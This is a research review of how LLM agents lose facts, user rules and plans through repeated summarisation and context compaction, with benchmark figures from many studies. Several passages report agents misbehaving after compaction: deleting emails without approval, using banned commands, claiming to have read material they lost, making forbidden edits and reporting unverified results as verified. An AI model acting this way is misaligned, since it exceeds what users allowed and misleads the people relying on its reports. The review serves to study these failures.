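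The training matters a great deal. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, ran MemAgent's procedure on the same 14-billion-parameter base model, apparently without the reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 62.2 per cent at 7,000 tokens to 21.6 per cent at 896,000. The share of correct answers that entered the memory stayed stable as texts grew longer, but at 896,000 tokens fewer than 30 per cent of those were still there at the end.

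Li and colleagues blame the losses on keeping the memory in a single block of text, where every update can overwrite anything. They split the memory into four blocks and rewrite only the one that has gone longest without a change, so each block is rewritten a quarter as often. With the same total memory and no training, this raised accuracy at 896,000 tokens to 49.7 per cent. However, the trained MemAgent scored 75.8 per cent at that length with one block, so heavy losses aren't inevitable with a single block.

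Even the trained agent sometimes fails, and Yu and colleagues describe a case that combines forgetting with false memory. The agent had to find the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer, had worked as a software engineer. Its memory had filled up with the headquarters of unrelated companies. At step 289, it read that Tata Consultancy Services was based in Mumbai and tried to add this to the end of its memory, but the length limit cut the entry off before the city. When the agent later shortened its memory, it recorded Faridabad, another company's headquarters, as Tata's. At step 433, it read that Warrier had worked for Tata and concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

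A second case shows the coin-toss problem in practice. The model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in a television episode. At step 143, it read that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's older brother, but judged this irrelevant because it did not yet know who the guest stars were. At step 215, it learned that Doyle-Murray was one of them, but by then its memory no longer included the fact about his brother.

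Later methods address these two failures separately. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to decide whether each chunk contains useful evidence. If it doesn't, the old memory stays unchanged, which avoids both clutter and needless copying. *MemDuet* (2026) screens the original chunks in parallel before any rewriting, for a similar purpose. Neither method ensures that the model will recognise a fact whose importance becomes clear only later. To recover such facts, *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) lets the agent search earlier versions of its memory. *MemReread* (2026) has the agent reread the document instead, because a fact the model never wrote down is missing from those versions too.

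## Summaries of summaries: which facts and instructions survive

MemAgent could keep an answer through 700 rewrites because it was given the question at the start. Agents doing open-ended work are rarely told in advance what they will need to remember. A user may mention once, in passing, that the team can't use a certain database, and the agent may not need this fact until much later. Several experiments from 2026 plant such details in a long history, have a language model summarise its own summaries, and count how many details remain.

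### Twenty constraints, three rounds

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation of 23,000 characters. Each decision appeared once and differed from common practice, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3. A model summarised the conversation and, after more work, summarised its own summary, for three rounds in all. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column divides each survival rate by the one before it.

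| Rounds | Total compression | Constraints still correct (%) | Kept from previous round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 17× | 62 | 68 |
| 3 | 31× | 46 | 74 |

If every round had kept 91 per cent, 75 per cent would have survived all three rounds. The second round did worst, partly because the first had left some damage that the survival rate doesn't show. The 9 per cent of constraints that failed in the first round were still partly right, whereas later failures were nearly all complete losses.

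The summary gets shorter with each round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of length. If the ratios refer to the original conversation, the third summary had about 740 characters, or 37 per constraint. A summary that short would probably have lost many constraints even if the model had written it directly from the full conversation. Zahn and Chana did not test this, so we don't know how much of the loss came from repetition.

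In their other main test, a model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, compressed 2,000 invented drug measurements once, from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. It then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12. The 40 per cent score is hard to accept as an estimate for all 2,000 facts, because only about 54 of them, under 3 per cent, would fit into 3,000 characters at their original length. In a follow-up with four models, Sonnet 4.5 recalled 25 per cent after twofold compression and nothing after fivefold, tenfold or twentyfold.

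Zahn and Chana also designed the alternative that scored 100 per cent in both main tests, a database of separate facts that they call Knowledge Objects. The paper's contact address is at Coretx, not a university, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. They leave extracting facts from ordinary conversation to future work, so the perfect score mainly shows that a database returns what someone has already put into it. Even then, a fifth of lookups failed when the question used unusual wording.

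### Why a lost constraint is hard to notice

The model failed the two tests in different ways. When it had lost a measurement for an invented compound, it had no default value to substitute and said so. But software always needs some retry limit, so a model that has lost the agreed one uses the common default. Zahn and Chana report that the model continued just as confidently after losing constraints such as a client's veto on the Redis database and a requirement to deploy only in the European Union.

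These errors all push towards ordinary practice, and the result looks normal to anyone who doesn't remember the original decision. Zahn and Chana chose only unusual constraints, so every loss mattered. In a real project, many decisions match the default, and losing those would do no harm.

Losing a requirement to ask permission can do more damage. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to tidy an inbox but not to delete emails without approval. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. Restating it in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

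*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that compaction preserved an average of only 17 per cent of user constraints on the same project's wider set of tests, far below the 91 per cent that Zahn and Chana found after one round. Zahn and Chana's conversation was only a few thousand tokens long, while the inbox agent compacted at 100,000 tokens, so their first-round figure probably overstates what survives in a long session.

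### Goals survive better than rules

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether three rules survived repeated compaction. Coding agents had to rebuild an existing program and were not allowed to copy it, use the internet, or derive their version from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

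The first summary therefore removed a third of the rules, while each of the next nine removed about 7 per cent of those remaining. This comparison is rough, because only the longer runs reached a tenth summary. In Zahn and Chana's test, by contrast, the first round did the least damage.

In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. One likely reason is that a summary of progress naturally includes the goal and the work done so far, while a prohibition concerns something that hasn't happened and is easy to leave out. The agent can recover much of the goal and its progress from its files, but the user's rules may exist only in the conversation.

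Results that an agent has computed itself can survive repeated rewriting well. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents and found that, after every rewrite, most models still had 92 to 100 per cent of the values they had computed. The rewriting raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, even though each prompt was shorter. Some agents also kept rechecking values that were still in memory. GPT-5.5 made 100 or more calls in 42 per cent of its runs with this kind of memory, and in none without it.

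### The same document with more summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji came closer to isolating the effect of repetition by varying how often an agent summarised. The agent, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a long document in chunks and periodically replaced its working memory with a summary. It recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of twelve facts from the document, and did worst when it had summarised most often. A version that archived every chunk and fetched the relevant one for each question recalled about 95 per cent at every frequency.

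Colaco and Lahjouji report losing roughly half the facts at every summarization frequency. Their results do not show the pattern they had predicted, in which errors grow faster than the number of summaries because a mistake in one summary can mislead the next. The share of facts lost ranged from 44 to 67 per cent, so the worst setting lost only one and a half times as much as the best. If the loss had grown only in proportion to the number of summaries, doubling that number would have raised a loss of 44 per cent to 88 per cent.

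If simple forgetting drops the same share of the remaining facts at each rewrite, the total loss grows more slowly each time. At a share of 30 per cent, the total is 30 per cent after one rewrite, 51 after two, 66 after three and 76 after four. Zahn and Chana found that losses grew faster than the number of rounds, from 9 per cent after one round to 54 after three, but their summaries were also getting shorter relative to the history. Colaco and Lahjouji tested only one very small model, so their recall figures may not apply to larger ones.

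### Fifty conversations with a growing summary

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test of ten memory systems. A simulated user has 50 conversations with an assistant, totalling about 122,000 tokens. The user states a set of personal facts during the first eight conversations and doesn't repeat them. Later conversations mention similar facts about other people. At ten points, the assistant answers questions about eight of the user's facts, and a program checks the answers against a key.

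One system rewrites its whole summary after every conversation. Another keeps the latest conversation intact and summarises everything older. A third adds, changes or deletes individual notes in a notebook, and a fourth stores the raw record and searches it. The table shows the percentage of the user's facts missing from memory at the end.

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
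|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of everything | 88 | 56 | 22 | 60 |
| Latest conversation plus summary | 88 | 97 | 30 | 88 |
| Notebook | 76 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Raw record with search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of summary may have up to 2 per cent as many words as the text they replace, so the compression ratio stays near 50 as the history grows. This avoids the main problem with Zahn and Chana's design. With Haiku 5.5, the system that kept the latest conversation answered 91 per cent of the fact questions at session 8 but only 8 per cent at session 50, even though its summary could by then be about six times as long and so had room for everything in the earlier one. This is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of the remaining facts in each of the 42 rewrites. However, new material competed for the extra space, so the test still doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

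Newer models did not always preserve more facts. Haiku 5.5 lost more than Haiku 4.5 with either kind of summary. Having the newer model take over the older one's memory at session 30 could also cause large losses. In the system that kept the latest conversation, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch.

With every model, the notebook lost fewer facts than either kind of summary, but the gap was large only with GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5. The notebook doesn't require rewriting every fact each time, but it also had no word limit, so some of its advantage may come from having more space.

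### Cut off, deleted or attached to the wrong person

One traced example shows how a fact can disappear without the model dropping it as unimportant. In session 4, the user mentions being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. At session 8, GPT-6 Luna's summary has 340 words, and the brand is at word 136. By session 30, the summary has grown to 1,255 words, and the brand is at word 1,164.

In the next five sessions, every rewrite exceeded the word limit even after a second attempt, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each. By session 35, the brand was gone. The assistant then usually said it didn't know, but at session 45 it named a different brand.

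The instructions contributed to this by requiring the model to preserve every name, number and list item within a strict word limit. The program deleted whatever did not fit, so whether the fact survived depended on its position in the text. MemAgent lost Mumbai in the same way, when its length limit cut off the end of an entry. A program that shortened the least useful parts instead of the last ones could avoid many of these losses.

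GPT-4o-mini lost the same fact from its notebook in two steps. It first recorded VelvetEssence as a store, so when the user asked about cosmetics, it named a neighbour's favourite brand from another note. Then, after session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5.

A fact can also survive but lose what it refers to. In another example, the user's budgeting app works with ZephyrBank, while an app used by someone called Alex works with StarlingBank. One system stored the second fact as a separate note that "it" works with StarlingBank, without recording which app "it" was. When the user asked about their own app, six of the seven systems that Zhu and colleagues examined gave Alex's bank. In three cases the search failed to retrieve the right context, and in the other three the memory no longer held the needed information.

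Limits on how an agent may use a claim can disappear in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which memory systems kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions, so the claim seemed to have more authority than it should. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored entry with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

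### A hundred compactions and an invented plan

The longest of these tests, from *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), suggests that loss can be sudden. Claude Haiku 4.5 audited 64 source files in 16 phases and had to include ten unrelated facts in its final report. The run involved 108 compactions. The first summary contained none of the facts, and only two of the 108 summaries contained any.

The other two summaries contained all ten facts. The agent had accidentally come across the facts again while searching files, and they disappeared again soon afterwards. No summary kept only some of them. The facts probably survived or vanished together because they formed a single block unrelated to the audit, whereas Zahn and Chana spread their constraints through a conversation about the project. An average survival rate can therefore hide very different risks. A rate of 50% could mean that every agent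 lost half the facts, or that half the agents lost all of them and the rest lost none.

In a second run, a program put the facts back into the agent's context after each of 138 compactions. This worked every time and added only about 240 tokens per compaction. Yet 85 of the summaries contained none of the facts, even though the text the model was summarising included them. The second run cost 36 per cent more than the first, but restoring the facts accounted for only part of the increase.

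Much of the extra cost came from a mistake about the task. Nobody had saved the list of phases and files, and after many compactions the agent began to follow an invented plan. It skipped two real phases, re-audited some files and at one point reported working on phase 52 of a 16-phase audit. The false plan carried over from each summary to the next. In an earlier pilot run, a summary included the claim that all ten facts had been kept, but it contained none of them.

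These results come from one run per condition with a small model, and the author also built the tool that restored the facts. They still show that a model can't tell whether a summary is complete from the summary alone. It has to check the summary against something else, such as the original task description.

### Adding conclusions instead of rewriting them

If the damage comes from rewriting, an agent could leave its old notes unchanged and only add new ones. In *ConCise*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that take several rounds of searching. After each round, the model writes a short conclusion, adds it to a list and discards the documents it has read. The next round starts from the question, the list and the new documents.

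The argument for an append-only list uses the data-processing inequality. A running summary can lose an early fact at any rewrite, whereas an append-only list passes each fact through the model only once. But the guarantee covers only what the model wrote down, so if the first conclusion omits a date, the date stays missing from that entry.

Yan and colleagues compared the method with keeping the full history, using three models, two sets of questions and two search methods. By the fourth and last round, the method had cut the input by 65 per cent on average. Accuracy rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in six and stayed the same in one. With a simple search method, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, probably because there was less irrelevant text to mislead the model. With a search method already trained to manage its searches, accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

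Yan and colleagues did not compare the list with a running summary, so the experiment doesn't show that adding is better than rewriting. Four rounds are also too few to show how the list would work over a long run. They describe the total input as proportional to the number of rounds, but it grows with the square of that number because the agent has to reread a growing list each round. This growth is slower than with the full history, but a very long task would eventually require compressing the list too.

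Repeated compression can also make mistakes permanent. One question asked which of two film directors had died first. The model first concluded that it could not tell, and it repeated that conclusion in the next two rounds despite new evidence. The same system answered correctly when it had its full history. Yan and colleagues suggested holding back uncertain conclusions or keeping the documents from the last few rounds, but they had not tested either idea.

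Facts that change cause a similar problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that after facts reversed, append-only memories did worse than no memory, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. Append-only notes are therefore safest for things that should not change without an explicit decision, such as a user's rules. The same review reports that extracting constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

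The review also suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes constraints to be lost. Part of its evidence is a comparison in which agents solved as many coding tasks with old tool outputs replaced by placeholders as they did with summarising. But as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the task's rules. The success of pinned constraints is better evidence, though the separate pass also told the model what to look for.

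### Keeping the original record

A *reversible memory* keeps the original record, so the agent can fetch a detail that its summary dropped. The archive in Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment is one example. The audit agent improvised another from its session logs when it had to write its final report. Its summaries contained none of the ten facts, so it searched the logs and found them all, using commands that its instructions banned.

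Colaco and Lahjouji argue that, for the same budget, a reversible memory is at least as good as an irreversible one, because the two differ only on questions that need something the summary dropped. The budget covers only the text the agent reads at one time, not the archive, which keeps growing. The argument also assumes that the agent finds the right passage in the archive.

Zhu and colleagues' results show how much depends on that assumption. The raw record kept every fact, but GPT-6 Luna's accuracy with it fell from 99 to 62 per cent over the 50 conversations. As similar facts about other people accumulated, the search increasingly returned those instead of the user's. With the notebook, which had lost 9 per cent of the facts, accuracy was still 87 per cent.

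Searching also brings back outdated information, so forgetting old versions is useful when only the latest one matters. When the user had changed something many times, such as a preferred place to work, the raw-record system gave an outdated answer 54 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Models using the notebook did so at most 8 per cent of the time, except for GPT-4o-mini, which did so half the time.

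An agent must also realise that it needs to look something up. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures come from direct questions, but users more often make requests that depend on a fact without asking for it. For example, a request for an email to "my gym" depends on the gym's name. When the questions were rephrased as requests like this, accuracy fell across the systems tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. Constraints are even harder to retrieve, because an agent that has forgotten a ban on Redis has no reason to search for one before using Redis.

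Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. When a fact had changed 20 or more times, GPT-6 Luna could not count its versions from search results. With 30 versions, even reading the whole history gave the right count only 6 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such values in an explicit form and updating them as changes arrive. To keep a count, an agent only needs to store one number and add one at every change. It can then give the exact total without keeping the earlier versions.

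## Compaction in coding and research agents

Much like the laboratory systems in the last three sections, commercial coding and research agents compact by replacing a long context with a summary and continuing from it. Products differ in how much of the conversation they keep unchanged instead of summarizing.

### How current agents compact

Compaction is usually triggered by a number of tokens. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who build on Claude can set a threshold, so that the server compacts during any request that reaches it, or ask for a summary whenever they choose. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, gives 50,000 tokens as the lowest threshold allowed. OpenAI's guide uses 200,000 in its examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes the institute's testing tool, which compacts by default when the model's context window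 is 90 per cent full. The tool can also warn the model beforehand to save details to a separate memory.

A summary prompt then tells the model what to write. For *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts from the published code or documentation of agent systems. Of these, 21 ask for decisions or next steps, but nine do not ask for the user's goals or constraints. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide the company has since archived, includes a prompt that tells the model to mark unconfirmed facts as "UNVERIFIED". The guide also warns that one false fact in a summary can distort the agent's later behaviour.

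Compaction can leave part of the conversation unchanged. Developers who request compaction from Claude can keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a handover summary but preserves the user's earlier instructions, according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps a configurable number of messages from the start and end of the context.

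At the next compaction, the model reads the previous summary and whatever has happened since. OpenClaw's prompt tells it to condense the old summary again and remove anything stale or duplicated. A program then checks the result, adds as many as 12 exact identifiers, such as file names, that the model left out, and asks for a second attempt if a required section is missing. If that attempt also fails, the program cancels the compaction.

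Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, a demonstration for Anthropic's developers, printed two successive summaries from a run in which an agent handled five support tickets. The threshold was only 5,000 tokens so that the agent would compact twice. The second summary omitted two details that were in the first: one customer's tracking number and the names of the products in another customer's mistaken delivery. Both tickets were already closed, so the loss did no harm, but the agent could no longer answer a follow-up question about those details from memory. In this demonstration, compaction also replaces the user's opening message, so after the first compaction the rules for handling tickets existed only in the summary. The main rules survived both compactions.

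Developers can't inspect an OpenAI summary in this way, because the server returns it encrypted. OpenAI states that tools added during a conversation survive repeated automatic compaction, but otherwise says only that the summary carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". To find out whether a particular rule survived, a developer has to ask the model or watch what it does.

### How often sessions compact

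The best count of compactions per coding session comes from *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project. It covers 8,058 publicly shared coding sessions with Claude and Codex, so it represents people whose coding logs are public, not all users of these products. It also excludes agents that do other kinds of work.

The project inferred compactions from context length. It counted a compaction when the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens from near the session's peak and did not quickly grow back. This method misses compactions of shorter contexts.

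| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction (%) | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| Mean compactions in those sessions | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 90th percentile in those sessions | 5 | 7 |
| 99th percentile in those sessions | 12 | 37 |

Across Claude and Codex, 8.8 per cent of sessions compacted at least once, and those sessions averaged 3.5 compactions. The difference between the two products may reflect different users, tasks or context limits, so it doesn't show that either handles long sessions better.

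Most sessions never compact. The 712 sessions that did compacted 2,520 times in total, so 72 per cent of compactions came after an earlier one in the same session. About 79 per cent of compactions happened between the agent's own tool calls, when the user had no chance to restate a forgotten rule in a new message. Runs with more than 100 compactions, like the audit in the previous section, are far outside the normal range for these sessions.

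### Plans that the summariser invents

When a prompt asks for next steps, the summariser has to work out a plan as well as record what happened. Min and Chen examined 667 OpenClaw summaries from tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the summariser. An automatic judge checked whether each entry contained information from a tool's output or from the previous summary. It found no such source for 3 per cent of exact identifiers and 68 per cent of to-do items.

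In a separate check, unsourced entries were correct almost as often as sourced ones (91 per cent compared with 92 per cent). But the agent treats both kinds as fact, so the wrong ones can do serious damage. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend hadn't asked for.

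In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in its summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three. Language models traced the failures to produce these counts, and nine of the failed runs came from a single scenario.

Min and Chen also separated first compactions from later ones.

| Compaction within a run | Entries without a source (%) | Unsourced decisions and to-dos per summary |
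|---|---|---|
| First | 29.2 | 4.3 |
| Second | 16.6 | 3.9 |
| Third or later | 12.6 | 3.8 |

The number of unsourced decisions and to-dos hardly changed, although only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary. In these runs, the model seems to have replaced old inventions with new ones rather than adding to them. But an entry counted as reappearing only if its wording was almost identical, so some apparently new entries may have been paraphrases of old ones.

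The falling share of unsourced entries doesn't show that later summaries were more accurate, either, because an invented claim that survives one compaction counts as sourced at the next. MaxIM's consistency reward has the same problem.

The proposed remedy is to delete every unsourced entry at each compaction, before the agent sees the summary. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent without compaction. Across two benchmarks and two models, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The paper does not break these results down by number of compactions, and its agents compacted at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens so that even short tasks would trigger compaction.

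Deletion can also remove correct information. In one task, it removed a note about who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instructions, but the other model, MiniMax-M3, failed in two of three runs. The method also doesn't count the user's instructions as a source, because they always stayed in context in these tests. In a longer conversation, it would have to treat earlier user messages as sources, or it could delete the user's rules.

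### Ten summaries of the same history

How much a compaction loses also depends on chance. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 summarise the same history ten times with the same prompt. Depending on the model, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20 to 34 per cent of the mean for a history of 4,000 tokens, and 43 to 172 per cent for one of 96,000 tokens.

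The summaries also varied more in content. Their average similarity to each other fell from 0.65–0.83 to 0.47–0.62, where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. This suggests that two agents with identical histories could continue from quite different accounts of them, though the measure doesn't show which facts were missing.

Summaries also grew much more slowly than the histories. They averaged about 1,000 tokens for a 2,000-token history and 3,000 tokens for a 98,000-token one. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. A lower threshold therefore makes each summary less compressed, and also more predictable, but the agent rewrites old material more often. In one test, an agent with a threshold of 16,000 tokens compacted 15 times, while one with a threshold of 96,000 compacted twice. The measurements cover single compactions, so they don't show which agent would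 have lost more by the end.

Cim and colleagues propose dividing the history into blocks, summarising the blocks in parallel and joining the results. Each call then has a short target, and the models were most consistent with short targets. The length of the combined summary grows with the number of blocks. Histories of 4,000 tokens produced summaries of about 1,080 tokens on average. If each block of that size did the same, a history of 96,000 tokens would produce a combined summary of about 26,000.

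### Using the agent's next steps as a test

A summary is good enough if the agent then acts as it would have with the full history. Three methods use this criterion, which resembles Poupart and Boutilier's proposal to judge a compressed belief by its effect on decisions.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep working from its full history while a model writes the summary in the background. The agent takes two to four more steps on average before the summary is ready. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans behind those steps, and the system repairs any summary that fails.

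*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) applies the comparison during training. After each compaction, it calculates the KL divergence between the model's predictions of its next words given the summary and given the original context, and it gives the summary a higher reward when the divergence is lower. It also trains the model to act after compaction as it would have with the original context.

*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary summary but adds up to 4,096 vectors after it. The language model processes these like words, although they don't correspond to any. A separate network learns to produce vectors that bring the model's predictions closer to those it would make with the full history. At the next compaction, this network takes both the old vectors and the old summary as input, so information can pass through several compactions without being converted to text.

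The table shows the percentage of tasks solved or the benchmark's own score. The tasks are bugs in real software for SWE-bench Verified, difficult research questions for the two BrowseComp tests, and business workflows for AutomationBench. Ranges cover the results at three compaction thresholds.

| Method and test | Model | Full history | Ordinary compaction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-9B | – | 20.4–23.4 | 29.2–30.8 |
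| Chen and colleagues, BrowseComp | Qwen3.5-9B | – | 52.7–55.3 | 57.3–58.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 58.2 | 62.8 |
| Xia and colleagues, AutomationBench | Qwen3.8-27B | – | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Xia and colleagues, BrowseComp | GLM-5.3-Flash | – | 84.9 | 89.0 |

Slipstream's accuracy gain comes from checking summaries, rather than from writing them in the background. When Chen and colleagues accepted every background summary without checking it, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction. The judge that checks the summaries rejected only 5 to 9 per cent of them on the coding tasks, but an agent may compact several times in a run. If it compacts five times and the judge rejects 7 per cent of summaries, about 30 per cent of runs will include at least one rejection.

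Omissions caused about 90 per cent of the failures that Chen and colleagues found. The rest included distortions such as turning an instruction to remove a function's calls from one file into an instruction to remove them everywhere. On the research questions, 97 per cent of the errors first affected the agent's behaviour in the next step, and on the coding tasks 88 per cent did so within three steps.

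But checking the next few steps can't ensure that an agent retains a rule that doesn't matter until later. While an agent is still reading emails, its actions don't show whether it remembers that it needs approval to delete them. The training signal in RECAP covers a longer period, up to the next compaction or the end of the run.

Better summaries account for only part of RECAP's gain. Rewarding summaries alone lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the research questions and raised it by 1.1 on the coding tasks. Training only the later actions raised both, by 2.1 and 0.3 points. Doing both raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the research questions and 4.3 on the coding tasks. The research result is less certain, since the test had only 150 questions and the trained model's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across four evaluation runs.

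REMORY's vectors seem to hold information that extra text does not. In a test of summarising documents with citations, the vectors raised a combined score for content and citations from 39.8 to 43.4, while adding text of the same length left it at 39.8. Agents with the vectors also repeated themselves less on BrowseComp and a set of command-line tasks, where identical tool outputs fell by 18 to 30 per cent and tool errors by 25 to 50 per cent. Xia and colleagues ran each configuration only once on those two tests, but five times on AutomationBench. People can't read the vectors to check what the agent remembers, and the same is true of OpenAI's encrypted summaries.

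None of these papers reports task success by the number of compactions in a run, but Chen and colleagues report it by compaction threshold, which changes how often the agent compacts. More frequent compaction did not consistently lower accuracy. With ordinary compaction on the coding tasks, Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better at the lowest threshold, while the larger Seed-OSS-36B did much better at the highest.

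Jiang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They held the total length of a run at 128,000 tokens and reduced the context window from 64,000 to 16,000, which increased the maximum number of segments from two to eight. On the research questions, RECAP's accuracy stayed between 60 and 63 per cent, even though it was trained with at most three compactions per run. A model with ordinary training, without compaction, got considerably worse as the window shrank.

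### Merging or selecting old material

Two other designs avoid rewriting everything each time. Factory, a company that sells coding agents, summarises only the newest stretch of a conversation and merges the result into a lasting summary with fixed sections. In *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), Factory tested its own product against compaction by Anthropic and OpenAI, using hundreds of compression points in real coding sessions. After each compression, an agent answered four questions about the earlier work, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

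Factory gave itself 3.70 out of 5, Anthropic 3.44 and OpenAI 3.35. It describes these as unweighted averages of six scores, but the published scores average 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which would reduce Factory's lead to about 0.2 points. Factory's summaries also kept twice as many tokens as OpenAI's (1.4 per cent of the original compared with 0.7), which may explain some of the difference. All three products scored lowest, from 2.2 to 2.5, on tracking which files the agent had used.

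Factory argues that merging stops details from drifting over repeated compressions. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show it, because the scores aren't broken down by number of compressions.

Yang and colleagues select original messages instead of summarising them. Their system keeps the full history outside the context, with a graph that records how much the model has attended to each message and which messages depend on which. When the user makes a new request, the system picks the messages that seem most relevant and adds others that they depend on. It always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file. They call this method RECAP, but it is unrelated to the training method of the same name.

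On coding tasks with a simulated user, the graph and Codex-style summarising scored about the same with Qwen3-Coder (28.5 and 28.7). On a second test, in which the user reveals the requirements over several turns, the graph solved 85.4 per cent of problems, compared with 75.4 for summarising and 65.6 for the full history. The full history probably did worst because it included the agent's own premature answers. The system can also restore messages it left out earlier. With Qwen3-Coder, it restored at least one in 70 per cent of the transitions between user turns.

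The rule about keeping user messages turned out to be essential. Without it, the selector once dropped a 9,116-character task description that asked for an analysis of a software issue. The agent claimed to have read the issue, invented a different bug and searched for files that didn't exist. It then made an unrelated edit, although the user had ruled out code changes. In another run, the selector dropped the record of the agent's own fix. The agent found the corrected code, decided that the problem had already been solved and repeated this until the session ended. In both cases, the agent could have recovered the missing information from its workspace, but it had no sign that anything was missing.

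### Errors that outlast the evidence against them

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from the first harmful error to the failure. Most of the errors they found entered the agents' working knowledge, such as a plan or a list of facts. A faulty summary corrupts the same kind of knowledge, though they did not study compaction itself.

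Wang and colleagues found that half of the errors entered within the first 18 per cent of the run. In the 88 runs where they could measure the distance from the error to the final failure in steps, the median was 5.5 steps, or two thirds of the run, and the longest was 126. Chen and colleagues found that compaction errors show within a few steps, but they looked for the first change in the agent's behaviour, while Wang and colleagues looked for the failed answer or the end of the run. Both findings can hold because a wrong belief can change the next action and still go unrecognised until the end.

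In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. A Bayesian filter updates its belief automatically when it receives an observation, but these agents had to notice that the evidence mattered.

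Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to problems in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

A language model produced these counts by following a written procedure, and they were not checked against human annotations. In the 88 runs that already had human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human choice 59 per cent of the time. It judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.
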